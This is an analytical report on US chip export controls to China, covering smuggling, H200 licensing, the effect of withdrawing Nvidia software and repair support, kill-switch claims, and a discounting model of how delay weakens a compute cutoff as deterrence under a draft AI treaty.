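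Some of China's AI chips arrived legally because the rules had gaps. The H800 and the H20 both met the limits in force when Nvidia designed them. According to Reuters reporting carried by CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards in October 2026. The card is a weaker product that complies with the current rules. At list prices the order is worth more than $35 billion.

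Smugglers supplied a large part of the rest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all the computing power in China. Epoch's estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 mainly because Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as more H100-equivalents. The two estimates overlap, but they are not independent because both build on an earlier CNAS estimate for 2024.

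In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (CBS News, *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*). But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, in *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules.

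Rented computing is the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the most uncertain. Chinese companies can use chips in Malaysia or Thailand that they could not import, including the newest ones. Zakaria doubts that the companies can use these chips for large training runs, because of delays on the connection to China. That seems mistaken, since the chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, inside the foreign data centre. A Reuters report in the Korea Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), says that Chinese companies train models this way.

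On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict the practice. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences to import advanced chips. Systems used by online retailers and social media companies are exempt, which could matter a great deal where such companies are among the main AI developers. If the rule works, it will test a penalty that takes effect much faster than a cutoff of chip sales.

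Chinese factories supplied the remaining 904,000. Epoch says that in 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing in China, at least by rated speed. It is hard to tell how much of this was a response to the controls, because Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry for years before they began. As long as Huawei built some of its accelerators with dies from the TSMC stockpile, its output also depended partly on earlier foreign deliveries.

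### Beijing's limits on the H200

In 2026 the Chinese government also restricted chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell to China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but still counts as one H100-equivalent.

The formal rule followed in January, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. A US laboratory had to test the chips, and the United States charged a 25 per cent tariff on them when they entered the country for testing.

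Nvidia restarted H200 production in March. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) reported then that Beijing had given full approval. But by May, none of the ten Chinese companies with American permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each had received any. They had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026).

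Washington licensed far more chips for China than companies delivered. A House committee disclosed in November that the government had approved about 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship (The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). The records marked the orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Didi as "not shipped" (Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026)).

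Tencent and ByteDance received the first known deliveries in August, 10,000 H200s each. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) says the companies could use the chips only in Hong Kong, which is outside China's customs border. A later CNA report says that some H200s had entered the mainland and that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. CNA also cites a July report by The Information that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total and wanted companies to keep them for training and use Chinese chips for inference.

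Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong warehouses for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. If the number is right, these chips had a third as much computing power as all the AI chips in mainland China at the end of 2025. They would serve as a stockpile in a cutoff. Washington could stop further shipments, but these chips are already on Chinese territory, and Beijing could admit them whenever it chose.

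On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China and had no current plans to resume (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). It gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter to 25 October. Three days after Nvidia's statement, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected no change in the American policy of allowing H200 sales (International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*). At the start of December 2026, Nvidia was shipping none of these chips to China, American policy still permitted the sales, and Beijing still restricted imports.

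China was short of advanced chips in 2026, and quoted prices had tripled in a year, but part of the shortage was Beijing's own choice, so the year is not a clean test of the chip controls. Beijing's choice does show that a government may accept less computing now in order to depend less on a supplier that could cut it off later. A threatened cutoff might therefore lead a state to stockpile chips or to reduce its dependence on them in advance. Beijing seems to be trying to reduce its dependence, while its companies would prefer to stockpile.

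### Failure, or slow success

Huang argues that the controls backfired. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. In testimony for Congress in December 2026, he said that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that Nvidia would profit from those sales, but some evidence supports him. China's computing power has grown every year, about half of the chips in the country are Chinese, and DeepSeek trained a strong model despite the controls.

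Those who favour the controls reply that China would have had far more AI chips without them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that sales would boost China's chip industry rather than hold it back. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest too. Epoch finds that the share of world AI computing owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time. Chinese companies also still smuggle Nvidia's chips, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic ones were as good.

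The controls did not reduce the amount of computing in China, even after three or four years, so they are not an example of a supply cutoff shrinking a stock. China's share did fall, which suggests that the controls had some effect, but it might have fallen without them because American companies spent extraordinary sums on data centres in these years. We can't separate the two causes without knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market, and there is no record of that. The 3.4 million chips in the 2026 licence applications suggest very high demand, but companies that expect a refusal may ask for more than they need.

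The H200 episode counts against one part of Huang's case, the claim that American chips keep China dependent. If they did, Beijing would presumably have kept buying them when it could, but it restricted them instead. Huang could answer that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to rely on American supply, and that an open market from the start would have turned out differently, and the episode fits that explanation too.

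The chip controls on China fell far short of a real cutoff, as a rough calculation shows. If every source of new computing had closed in October 2023, including smuggling, foreign rentals and Chinese factories, China would have kept its 218,000 H100-equivalents. With 9 per cent failing each year, about 177,000 would have been left at the end of 2025. Epoch's sales figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million, which puts China's starting share of the world's stock at perhaps an eighth. That share would have fallen to under 1 per cent in a little over two years. China's actual share at the end of 2025, counting chips on its territory, was still about a tenth.

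Yet the 177,000 remaining H100-equivalents, if linked, could have completed a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, in around 80 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The slower connections of the A800 and H800 and the distances between their owners' data centres would make that harder. Neither obstacle would matter much at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, because DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s alone could reach it in about two weeks.

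## Withdrawing software, repairs and spare parts

Governments that stop chip deliveries could also make the chips' maker stop providing drivers, libraries, firmware updates, repairs and spare parts. A cluster would keep working at first, because most of its software would still run in the last version installed. The harm would come mainly from broken hardware that nobody could fix. As a rough estimate, losing all of this support would add one to four percentage points to the share of chips lost each year.

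Some direct evidence already comes from China, where Nvidia is not allowed to repair or replace restricted chips and a local industry has grown up to repair them.

### What a running cluster takes from its vendor

Nvidia's firmware runs on the accelerator, and its driver lets the host computer control the accelerator. CUDA runs on top of the driver and includes libraries of ready-made code for common operations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. The owner also relies on Nvidia or its partners for new boards, network equipment and people who can diagnose unusual faults.

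The table sets out what the owner would lose. The timings are estimates.

| Support | What stops | When it starts to hurt | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, CUDA and libraries | New versions and bug fixes | After months or years | The last version, copies from abroad, the owner's programmers |
| Firmware | Fixes to the chip's control code | When a serious bug appears | Avoiding the work that triggers the bug |
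| Security fixes | Patches for new weaknesses | Within weeks if outsiders use the cluster | Disconnecting the cluster from other networks |
| Paid licences | The right to use some products, and technical help | When the term ends or Nvidia terminates | Free or open-source tools |
| Warranty replacement | New boards for failed ones | From the first failures | Spares, independent repair, smuggled chips |
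| Other boards and network parts | Replacements from Nvidia | When the owner's spares run out | Parts from broken machines, other makers |
| Field engineers | Expert diagnosis | At the first unfamiliar fault | The owner's staff, independent repairers |

### Software that keeps working

Nvidia's *EULA* (2025), the licence for the driver and CUDA, has no expiry date, so software installed before a withdrawal would keep running for as long as the hardware lasted. Nvidia supplies updates "at its option" and could stop them without breaking the contract.

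The licence also lets Nvidia terminate if it decides to stop providing the software in a particular country. Users there would then have to stop using CUDA and destroy their copies. But no technical lock enforces the clause, and disputes under the licence go to courts in Santa Clara County, California. A government that had just broken a treaty would be unlikely to make its data centres comply. A multinational company with offices and bank accounts in the United States might comply anyway, so the clause could have some effect on privately owned chips.

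Nvidia's software licence already forbids any use that breaks American export law. People in China have still run smuggled H100s, presumably with Nvidia's software, since the chips are of little use without it.

Updates normally arrive so infrequently that losing them would take time to matter. Nvidia's production branches, the lines of driver versions meant for data centres, get bug fixes and security updates every quarter for up to a year, according to its *Driver Lifecycle*. Long-term branches get them for much longer, and an older Nvidia policy put the period at three years. An owner whose updates stopped would miss nothing until the next quarterly release. When a branch reaches its end of life, Nvidia stops fixing it, but installed copies keep working. The long-term branch R470 reached that point in July 2024, according to Nvidia's list of data-centre drivers.

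Owners often upgrade because they have bought new chips that the old driver does not recognise. This reason would disappear under a complete cutoff, since there would be no new Nvidia chips. New AI models would cause more trouble. Developers write them with frameworks (general programming tools such as PyTorch), and new versions of a framework eventually drop support for old versions of CUDA. The owner would then have to keep using an old version of the framework or adapt the new one. PyTorch is open source, so a state with good programmers could adapt it, although the work would grow every year.

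The greatest harm from losing Nvidia's software updates might be missing future gains in speed. Alpine Macro credits better software with doubling or tripling the A100's speed. Spread over five years, that is a gain of 15 to 25 per cent a year, which is more than the 9 per cent of chips that would fail each year on the pessimistic reading of Meta's data. A state that missed all of this gain would fall further behind its rivals, although its chips would be no slower than on the day support ended. It would probably miss only part of the gain, because improvements tend to be largest early in a chip's life and customers find some on their own, as DeepSeek did with its H800s.

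Keeping new driver versions from the target would also be difficult, because the same file works on an H100 in Singapore or Shanghai and any customer abroad could pass it on. Nvidia could make future versions check with a server before they run, but the target could keep using the last version without this check.

Chinese companies' purchases suggest that they value CUDA highly. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*, citing the Financial Times, reports that they bought more than a million of these cards in a year. Huawei's Ascend 910C is better than these cards in most areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, but most AI frameworks support CUDA and many companies have tuned their own code for it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less popular. A company that lost Nvidia's support would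 have the same reasons to keep its existing chips and CUDA version, at least until it had moved its code to CANN.

### Firmware and security

Outsiders would find firmware harder to maintain than a framework. To correct it properly, they would need Nvidia's source code and, on chips that check for the maker's digital signature, Nvidia's signing key. The GPU System Processor, the weak point of the GPUs on Delta, runs firmware of this kind. If a serious bug was found there after support ended, the owner might only be able to avoid the type of work that caused it. By then, though, Nvidia would have spent months or years fixing the firmware on most installed chips.

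Missing security patches would hurt some owners much sooner than others. A cloud company lets strangers run programs on its machines, so a known weakness might let one customer read another's data. A government training a forbidden model could disconnect the cluster from outside networks and admit only its own staff. Foreign intelligence services might still get in, and unpatched software would make that easier. The violator would face a real risk of theft or sabotage, but the missing patches would not reduce its number of working chips.

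### Licences and services that end

Nvidia sells some products, including its AI Enterprise software and some networking software, through perpetual licences and subscriptions under a separate Software License Agreement (Nvidia, 2026). A customer with a perpetual licence can keep using the last supported version after paid support runs out. A subscription ends automatically and without notice when its term expires, and updates and technical help end with it.

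A "perpetual" licence has no end date, but Nvidia can still terminate the agreement, with advance written notice, if it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with the law. The customer must then stop using the software and destroy all copies. A government order against supplying the target could therefore end both kinds of licence.

Whether the software then stops working depends on the product. Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Software Lifecycle Policy* mentions a licence server for the software that divides a GPU among several virtual machines. An owner who could no longer obtain valid licences might lose the ability to divide chips this way. A company that rents out fractions of a chip would soon notice the loss, but a large training run uses thousands of whole chips and doesn't need to divide them.

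Nvidia could also end its monitoring service. In May 2026 Nvidia (2026) released Fleet Intelligence, which collects data on temperature, power use, memory errors and other signs of trouble from an owner's GPUs. It sends the data to a service that Nvidia runs, so that problems can be caught before parts fail. If Nvidia closed the account, the owner would lose the central display and its alerts, but could still use Data Center GPU Manager, an Nvidia tool that runs locally. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the local tool has no central display and usually needs custom work to connect it to other systems. That programming would take a large operator a few weeks.

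### Whether anyone can switch off a sold chip

Shutting down installed chips remotely would end the lag at once. On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company over concerns that others could track H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). It demanded that Nvidia explain the chips' "backdoor safety risks", meaning risks from hidden ways into a system.

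The regulator gave two reasons for concern in a statement quoted by TRT World (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips already contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Such a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out, so it was not a finding against Nvidia.

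Nvidia denied the claim the same evening. In August it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia argues that any built-in switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers to exploit. Its main example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993 and that gave officials a way to read the messages. Researchers found design flaws that made it possible to tamper with the chip. Nvidia also rejects the comparison between a kill switch and a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use that feature.

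Nvidia had an interest in denying that its chips contained a shutdown switch, since confirming one would have ended its sales in China, but the denial is probably true. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a shutdown mechanism in these chips, and there is no known case of Nvidia using one, although American officials have had reason for years to want smuggled H100s switched off. We can't completely rule out a secret mechanism saved for a war, since it would fit the same facts. But it would have to receive a command, and an owner worried about that could keep the cluster off the internet.

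Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence, too, has no means of disabling a GPU or changing its behaviour, though it can show where the GPU is. Owners install the software themselves and can inspect its code. It was voluntary at first, but by November 2026 Nvidia required it of Southeast Asian providers that wanted to become its official cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware. On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) ("Nvidia Fleet Intelligence mandatory for foreign neoclouds") says the software only reads data and that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect.

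The system covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about half a per cent of the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres. TechRadar also reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for owners who fail to comply. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell them more chips, but a cutoff would already have stopped those sales. As of December 2026, the maker of a standard AI chip has no known way to turn it off after the sale, though it would have one if the chip were designed to need an on-chip licence.

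### Repairs without Nvidia

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces defective GPUs that are under warranty, which normally lasts three years. If a country's stock of chips had been growing 2.5-fold a year, about 94 per cent of them (1 − 0.4³) would be less than three years old at the cutoff, so nearly all would lose a valid warranty.

A replacement GPU is a new accelerator, however, so a complete cutoff would already stop its delivery. The calculations for a frozen stock already include every permanent failure as an unreplaced loss, so counting the end of warranties separately would double-count those losses. If an agreement's cutoff left out warranty replacements, the target's stock would hardly shrink for the first few years.

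Withdrawing support also deprives chip owners of Nvidia's repairs, parts and expertise. Owners of restricted chips in China already do without these. In July 2025 about a dozen small companies there were repairing these chips, mainly H100s and A100s, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. The repairs are legal in China, although the people interviewed did not want to be named.

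One firm in Shenzhen had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years before it began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners set up a new company that repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, charging 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) a chip. The company tested the chips in a room for 256 servers that reproduced the conditions of a customer's data centre. A second firm, which had previously rented out GPUs, could repair up to 200 chips a month for about 10 per cent of the original selling price. The two firms ran software tests, worked on fans and circuit boards, diagnosed and repaired memory faults, and replaced broken parts.

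These prices are low compared with what a working chip earns. In late 2026 an H100 earned $2.25 an hour above its running cost, enough to cover a $2,800 repair in 52 days. Buying a substitute costs far more. In 2025 an eight-chip H20 server cost more than a million yuan, or over 125,000 yuan per chip, and an H20 has only a fraction of the H100's arithmetic speed. By late 2026 an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $110,000 per chip in China. Owners would clearly pay for any repair with a reasonable chance of working.

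It is less clear whether the repairers could keep up. The two firms together could fix up to 700 chips a month, or 8,400 a year. If the other ten each matched the smaller firm, all twelve could fix about 32,000 a year. Chinese customers legally bought about 435,000 A100s, A800s and H800s, so that capacity would cover a fault rate of about 7 per cent a year among those chips, or perhaps 4 per cent if smuggled chips doubled the number. A well-run stock would need roughly that much repair capacity. But the other ten firms' volumes are a guess, and the two known firms may reach their maximum only in a busy month. Those two alone would cover a fault rate of 2 per cent at most.

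Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. If that means half of GPUs need a repair within two to five years, 13 to 29 per cent need one each year. The 435,000 chips would then need at least 56,000 repairs a year, well more than the repair trade seemed able to do. Large companies may do many repairs themselves, which would explain some of the gap. The sources' estimate may also be too pessimistic, because people in the repair business mostly see chips that have broken. The estimate is also of how often chips need repair, so it gives little indication of how many are lost for good.

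An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The growth of the repair trade is strong evidence against the economic claim. Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* explains that owners would rather fix their chips because they are scarce and have no warranty. Nvidia may be right about the technical difficulty of some repairs. A workshop can replace a fan or a component on the circuit board, but it cannot fix a dead processor. Memory is also difficult to repair, because the fast memory in an H100 shares a sealed package with the processor.

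Reuters does not report how many repairs succeed or how long repaired chips last, the two figures that would be most useful for determining how much a withdrawal of support would hurt. The repair volumes it reports date from July 2025, and the trade may well have grown since then as the chips have aged.

### Spare parts and stripped machines

Owners without a supplier can take parts from broken machines. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and 9 per cent of the GPUs fail in a year, scattered at random. The share of servers with all eight still working is

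0.91^8 ≈ 0.47

Only 470 servers would be complete. If technicians moved working GPUs from some incomplete servers into others, about 910 servers would be complete and about 90 would be empty.

The 90 empty servers can then provide spare fans, power supplies, circuit boards and network cards. If 5 per cent of the original servers also lost a main board that year, the data centre would still have 950 good boards for 910 sets of GPUs, so the board failures would not reduce the number of working servers. As long as the other parts fail more slowly than the GPUs, stripping empty servers can supply most of the replacements.

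AI clusters are well suited to reusing parts from broken machines because they contain thousands of identical units. They also tolerate bad parts better than many machines. An airline has to ground a plane with a doubtful engine part because a failure in flight could kill the passengers, but a data centre can run a doubtful accelerator until it fails and then restart the job from the last saved copy.

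Network equipment is a weaker point. Many companies make cables and optical connectors, but only Nvidia makes the switches that connect its GPUs through NVLink. A failed switch can cut off several working GPUs, which could then still do inference but not join a large training run. The newest liquid-cooled racks use these switches to link many more GPUs than an eight-GPU server contains, so one missing part could idle more chips. The repair trade described in 2025 worked mainly on the older H100 and A100, and its skills may not transfer easily to these racks.

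Smuggling can supply parts as well as whole machines. Jensen Huang told the Senate that smuggled chips come from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), and a spare switch or circuit board could presumably take the same route. Smuggled goods are expensive. Tom's Hardware reports that a rack of B300s sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. But an owner might pay several times the normal price for a switch if it brought dozens of idle GPUs back into use.

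### How much faster the stock would shrink

Let h be the share of chips that develop a hardware fault in a year, and q the share of those that someone returns to service. The annual loss is

f = h × (1 − q)

The 9 per cent figure from Meta's Llama 3 run is a reasonable high value for h because it counts every GPU and memory fault. The table shows the loss for different values of q.

| Faulty chips returned to service | Annual loss | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
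|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 3% | 91% | 86% |
| Half | 4.5% | 87% | 79% |
| One-third | 6% | 83% | 73% |
| None | 9% | 75% | 62% |

If two-thirds of faulty chips return to service with Nvidia's help and between a third and a half without it, withdrawal would raise the annual loss by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. If only 6 per cent of chips developed a fault each year, the increase would be 1 to 2 points. Shortages of switches and other parts might add as much as another point in the early years. Together these assumptions give the estimate of one to four points for the first five years or so. The values of q are judgements, since no study has measured them.

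Even with no repairs (the bottom row of the table), the loss only reaches the 9 per cent already used for a frozen stock. That rate therefore partly allows for the end of support, and adding another four points would count many of the same faults twice.

If losing Nvidia's help with repairs raised a state's annual chip losses from 3 to 7 per cent, half the stock would be gone in just under 10 years instead of 23. The effect on a forbidden training run would be much smaller. A stock of one million H100s that initially took about 15 days to complete 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 18 days after three years, compared with 16 if Nvidia had continued to help.

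A hidden defect could make the loss much larger. Oak Ridge recovered from Titan's faulty resistors because Nvidia helped to identify the bad boards and replacements were available for half the machine. If the same fault appeared after a cutoff, the owner would have to identify it alone and repair thousands of boards or strip them for parts. If boards failed at 20 per cent a year, as Titan's old ones did, half the stock would be gone in about three years. A stock bought mostly within two years may contain only one or two chip designs, so a single defect could affect much of it. Neither the governments imposing a cutoff nor the target could know in advance whether such a defect would appear.

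## How delay weakens a cutoff as punishment

A government considering breaking a compute agreement weighs what it would gain now against what it would lose later. A chip cutoff might eventually do it great harm, but much of that harm would come years later, and governments tend to care less about distant losses. On simple assumptions, the delay weakens the punishment by about a fifth if the other members keep buying chips, and by about 70 per cent if the agreement has frozen everyone's stock. The cutoff comes too late if the violator can train a forbidden model in a few weeks and the model gives it a lasting advantage.

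### From the violation to the loss

The life of the installed chips is only the last part of the delay. Before that, the other members have to detect the violation, work out who was responsible and decide what to do, and chips already on their way may still arrive. Arms controllers have long treated some of these steps separately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty, which distinguished collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

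The table gives rough lengths for each part, using the draft by Scher and colleagues where it sets a deadline.

| Part of the delay | What takes the time | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing a forbidden run or a hidden cluster | Hours at a site with inspectors, perhaps years for a small hidden one |
| Attribution | Establishing who did it and whether it broke the rules | About a week if the suspect cooperates |
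| Decision | Agreeing to impose a cutoff | Days to months; the draft sets no deadline |
| Goods in transit | Delivering and installing chips already sold | About three months |
| Life of the stock | Losing enough computing to matter | Eight months to decades, depending on the measure |

Small clusters are the hardest to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as an agreement has to control smaller amounts of computing. More actors can then break the rules, which makes enforcement more expensive. But small clusters are also slow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s need 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 100 need 117 days. Their timetable similarly calls for registering clusters of 10,000 or more on the first day, those of 1,000 by day 10 and those of 100 by day 100. If inspectors kept to this timetable, they would find most clusters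 at about the time those clusters could first finish a forbidden run.

The draft sets short deadlines to speed up attribution. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the executive council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The accusers don't have to prove intent, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. But a government could still blame a company that acted without its knowledge. Five days is also long enough for about 2,300 H100s to finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

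The decision could take longer. The United States or China could veto a finding against itself or an inspection on its own territory. Governments that control chip exports could stop deliveries without the council, but the target might doubt that they would do so promptly or for long. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes American policy as erratic. The Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's main chip export rule in May 2025 and later relaxed the controls on the H200, while Congress worked on tightening them.

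The governments imposing a cutoff partly determine how many chips get through after the decision. The US government gave Huawei's suppliers 120 days to finish orders but put its 2023 chip restrictions into effect within a week. Under the draft, members would have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and wait for approval, so the coalition would know which shipments were pending and could stop them.

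With competent inspectors and a quick decision, everything before the last row of the table might take three or four months. It could easily take a year if the cluster was hidden or the governments disagreed.

### An early gain against a later loss

Suppose a violation is worth b a year to a state, starting at once, and the punishment costs it c a year, starting after L years. The state values next year's gains and losses at a fraction d of this year's, those of the year after at d², and so on. The number d is its discount factor. If the gain and the loss both continue indefinitely, the gain is worth

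b + bd + bd² + … = b / (1 − d)

The loss adds up in the same way but starts L years later, so it is worth c × d^L / (1 − d). The punishment deters if the loss is the larger of the two, which means

c > b / d^L

At d = 0.8, the yearly loss has to be 1.06 times the yearly gain if it starts after three months, and 1.95 times if it starts after three years. If breaking the agreement were worth $10 billion a year, a punishment that took three years to begin would have to cost more than $19.5 billion a year.

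| Delay before the loss starts | Loss needed at d = 0.95 | At d = 0.8 | At d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 × gain | 1.06 × gain | 1.19 × gain |
| 1 year | 1.05 × gain | 1.25 × gain | 2 × gain |
| 3 years | 1.17 × gain | 1.95 × gain | 8 × gain |
| 7 years | 1.43 × gain | 4.77 × gain | 128 × gain |

The table is an illustration, and nobody has measured b, c or d for any government. It mainly shows how much deterrence depends on a leader's patience. A leader who expects to rule for decades might be near the left-hand column, while one who fears losing a war or an election next year might be near the right-hand column, where a seven-year delay makes deterrence hopeless.

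The state may also doubt that the punishment will come. If it puts the chance at p, the condition becomes c > b / (p × d^L). With p = 0.5, d = 0.8 and a three-year delay, the loss has to be almost four times the gain.

Game theorists study similar choices in repeated games, where players can punish each other later for cheating now. If everyone sees cheating at once, players cooperate only if d is high enough. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) covers players who need time to detect cheating by statistical tests. If a violation can go unnoticed for τ periods, the same condition applies to d^τ instead of d. The formula above has d^L for the same reason. A state deciding whether to cheat cares when the loss arrives, and it matters little whether the delay comes from members being slow to notice or chips being slow to fail.

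In the usual repeated game, however, the punishment also ends the gain, because cheating stops paying once the others stop cooperating. The condition is then

c > b × (1 / d^L − 1)

At d = 0.8, the loss needs to be only 0.06 times the gain after a three-month delay, but 0.95 times the gain after a three-year delay. The necessary punishment is about 17 times larger because the violator also enjoys the gain for longer. Which formula applies depends on whether the members can end the gain. They can do so by finding the chips if a state secretly runs more than its quota, but a state that trains a forbidden model keeps the model.

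Other research also suggests that delay can undermine cooperation, though none of it concerns chips. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) summarises two earlier results. Fudenberg and colleagues proved only that cooperation is possible when players observe each other late, provided they wait long enough before responding. Friedman and colleagues let players switch strategy at any moment and found that cooperation increased as reactions became faster.

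### A loss that grows gradually

A cutoff doesn't leave a state unharmed for three years and then impose the full loss overnight. The loss grows as the stock falls further behind what the state would otherwise have had. Suppose the stock's value, by whatever measure the state cares about, decays at a continuous rate k. After t years the state is losing c × (1 − e^(−kt)) a year, where c is now the loss it would suffer with no useful chips left. If it discounts the future at a continuous rate r, the total loss is worth

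c/r − c/(r + k) = (c/r) × k/(r + k)

An immediate loss of c a year would have a present value of c/r. The cutoff is therefore k / (r + k) times as severe as an immediate loss.

A rate of r = 0.22 is about the same as d = 0.8. The rate k is the sum of the rate at which the state's own chips fail (0.09 if 9 per cent fail each year) and the rate at which the stock it compares itself with grows (0.92 if that stock multiplies by 2.5 each year).

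| Stock used for comparison | k | Force kept at r = 0.05 | At r = 0.22 | At r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5 times a year | 1.01 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| Grows 10% a year | 0.19 | 79% | 46% | 27% |
| Frozen | 0.09 | 65% | 30% | 16% |

In the first formula, 82 per cent corresponds to a delay of about 11 months before the full loss, and 30 per cent to a delay of five and a half years.

These figures are also only an illustration, and several of the assumptions behind them favour the cutoff. They count time from when deliveries stop, which leaves out detection and the other early steps. If those steps take a year, the 82 per cent falls to 66 and the 30 per cent to 24. If the failure rate is 3 per cent instead of 9, the figure for a frozen stock is 12 per cent.

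The formula also assumes that the cutoff is permanent. Suppose instead that each year governments have about a one in four chance of lifting it, after which the state soon recovers. If rivals are growing, the cutoff then has 66 per cent of the force of an immediate loss that governments might lift in the same way. If stocks are frozen, it has 15 per cent. Doubts about whether a penalty will last weaken a slow penalty more than an immediate one, because the worst effects of a slow penalty come late. Chatham House's complaint about American inconsistency is therefore a serious one for anyone who hopes to use chip cutoffs as a deterrent.

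The most doubtful assumption is that harm rises in proportion to the missing computing. A company selling AI services might lose most of its customers after falling slightly behind. A state that only wants to finish one forbidden run is not harmed until it has too few working chips to do so. If it started with a million H100s, needed to finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, and lost 9 per cent of its chips to failure each year, it would not reach that point for nearly eight years. The first formula suits this state better, and at d = 0.8 it requires a loss about six times the gain.

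### Breakout before the punishment

The analysis so far assumes that the gain arrives yearly. A forbidden training run might instead bring a single large, lasting gain, such as a military lead that no later loss of chips can undo. The state then compares that gain, B, with the total loss the cutoff could ever cause it.

A cutoff can't take more from a state than the whole value of its AI computing, which we can call V a year. At d = 0.8, losing all of it immediately and permanently would be a loss of V / (1 − 0.8), or 5V. The loss is about 2.5V with a three-year delay, and about 1.5V with a frozen stock that decays at 9 per cent a year. If B is larger than this maximum loss, making the cutoff stricter doesn't help. The new model might even help the state escape the punishment, for example by speeding up the design of its own chips.

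With a million linked H100s, a state's breakout time for a training run the size of Grok 4's could be about two weeks. Even a prompt supply cutoff would not affect its stock of installed chips until well after that.

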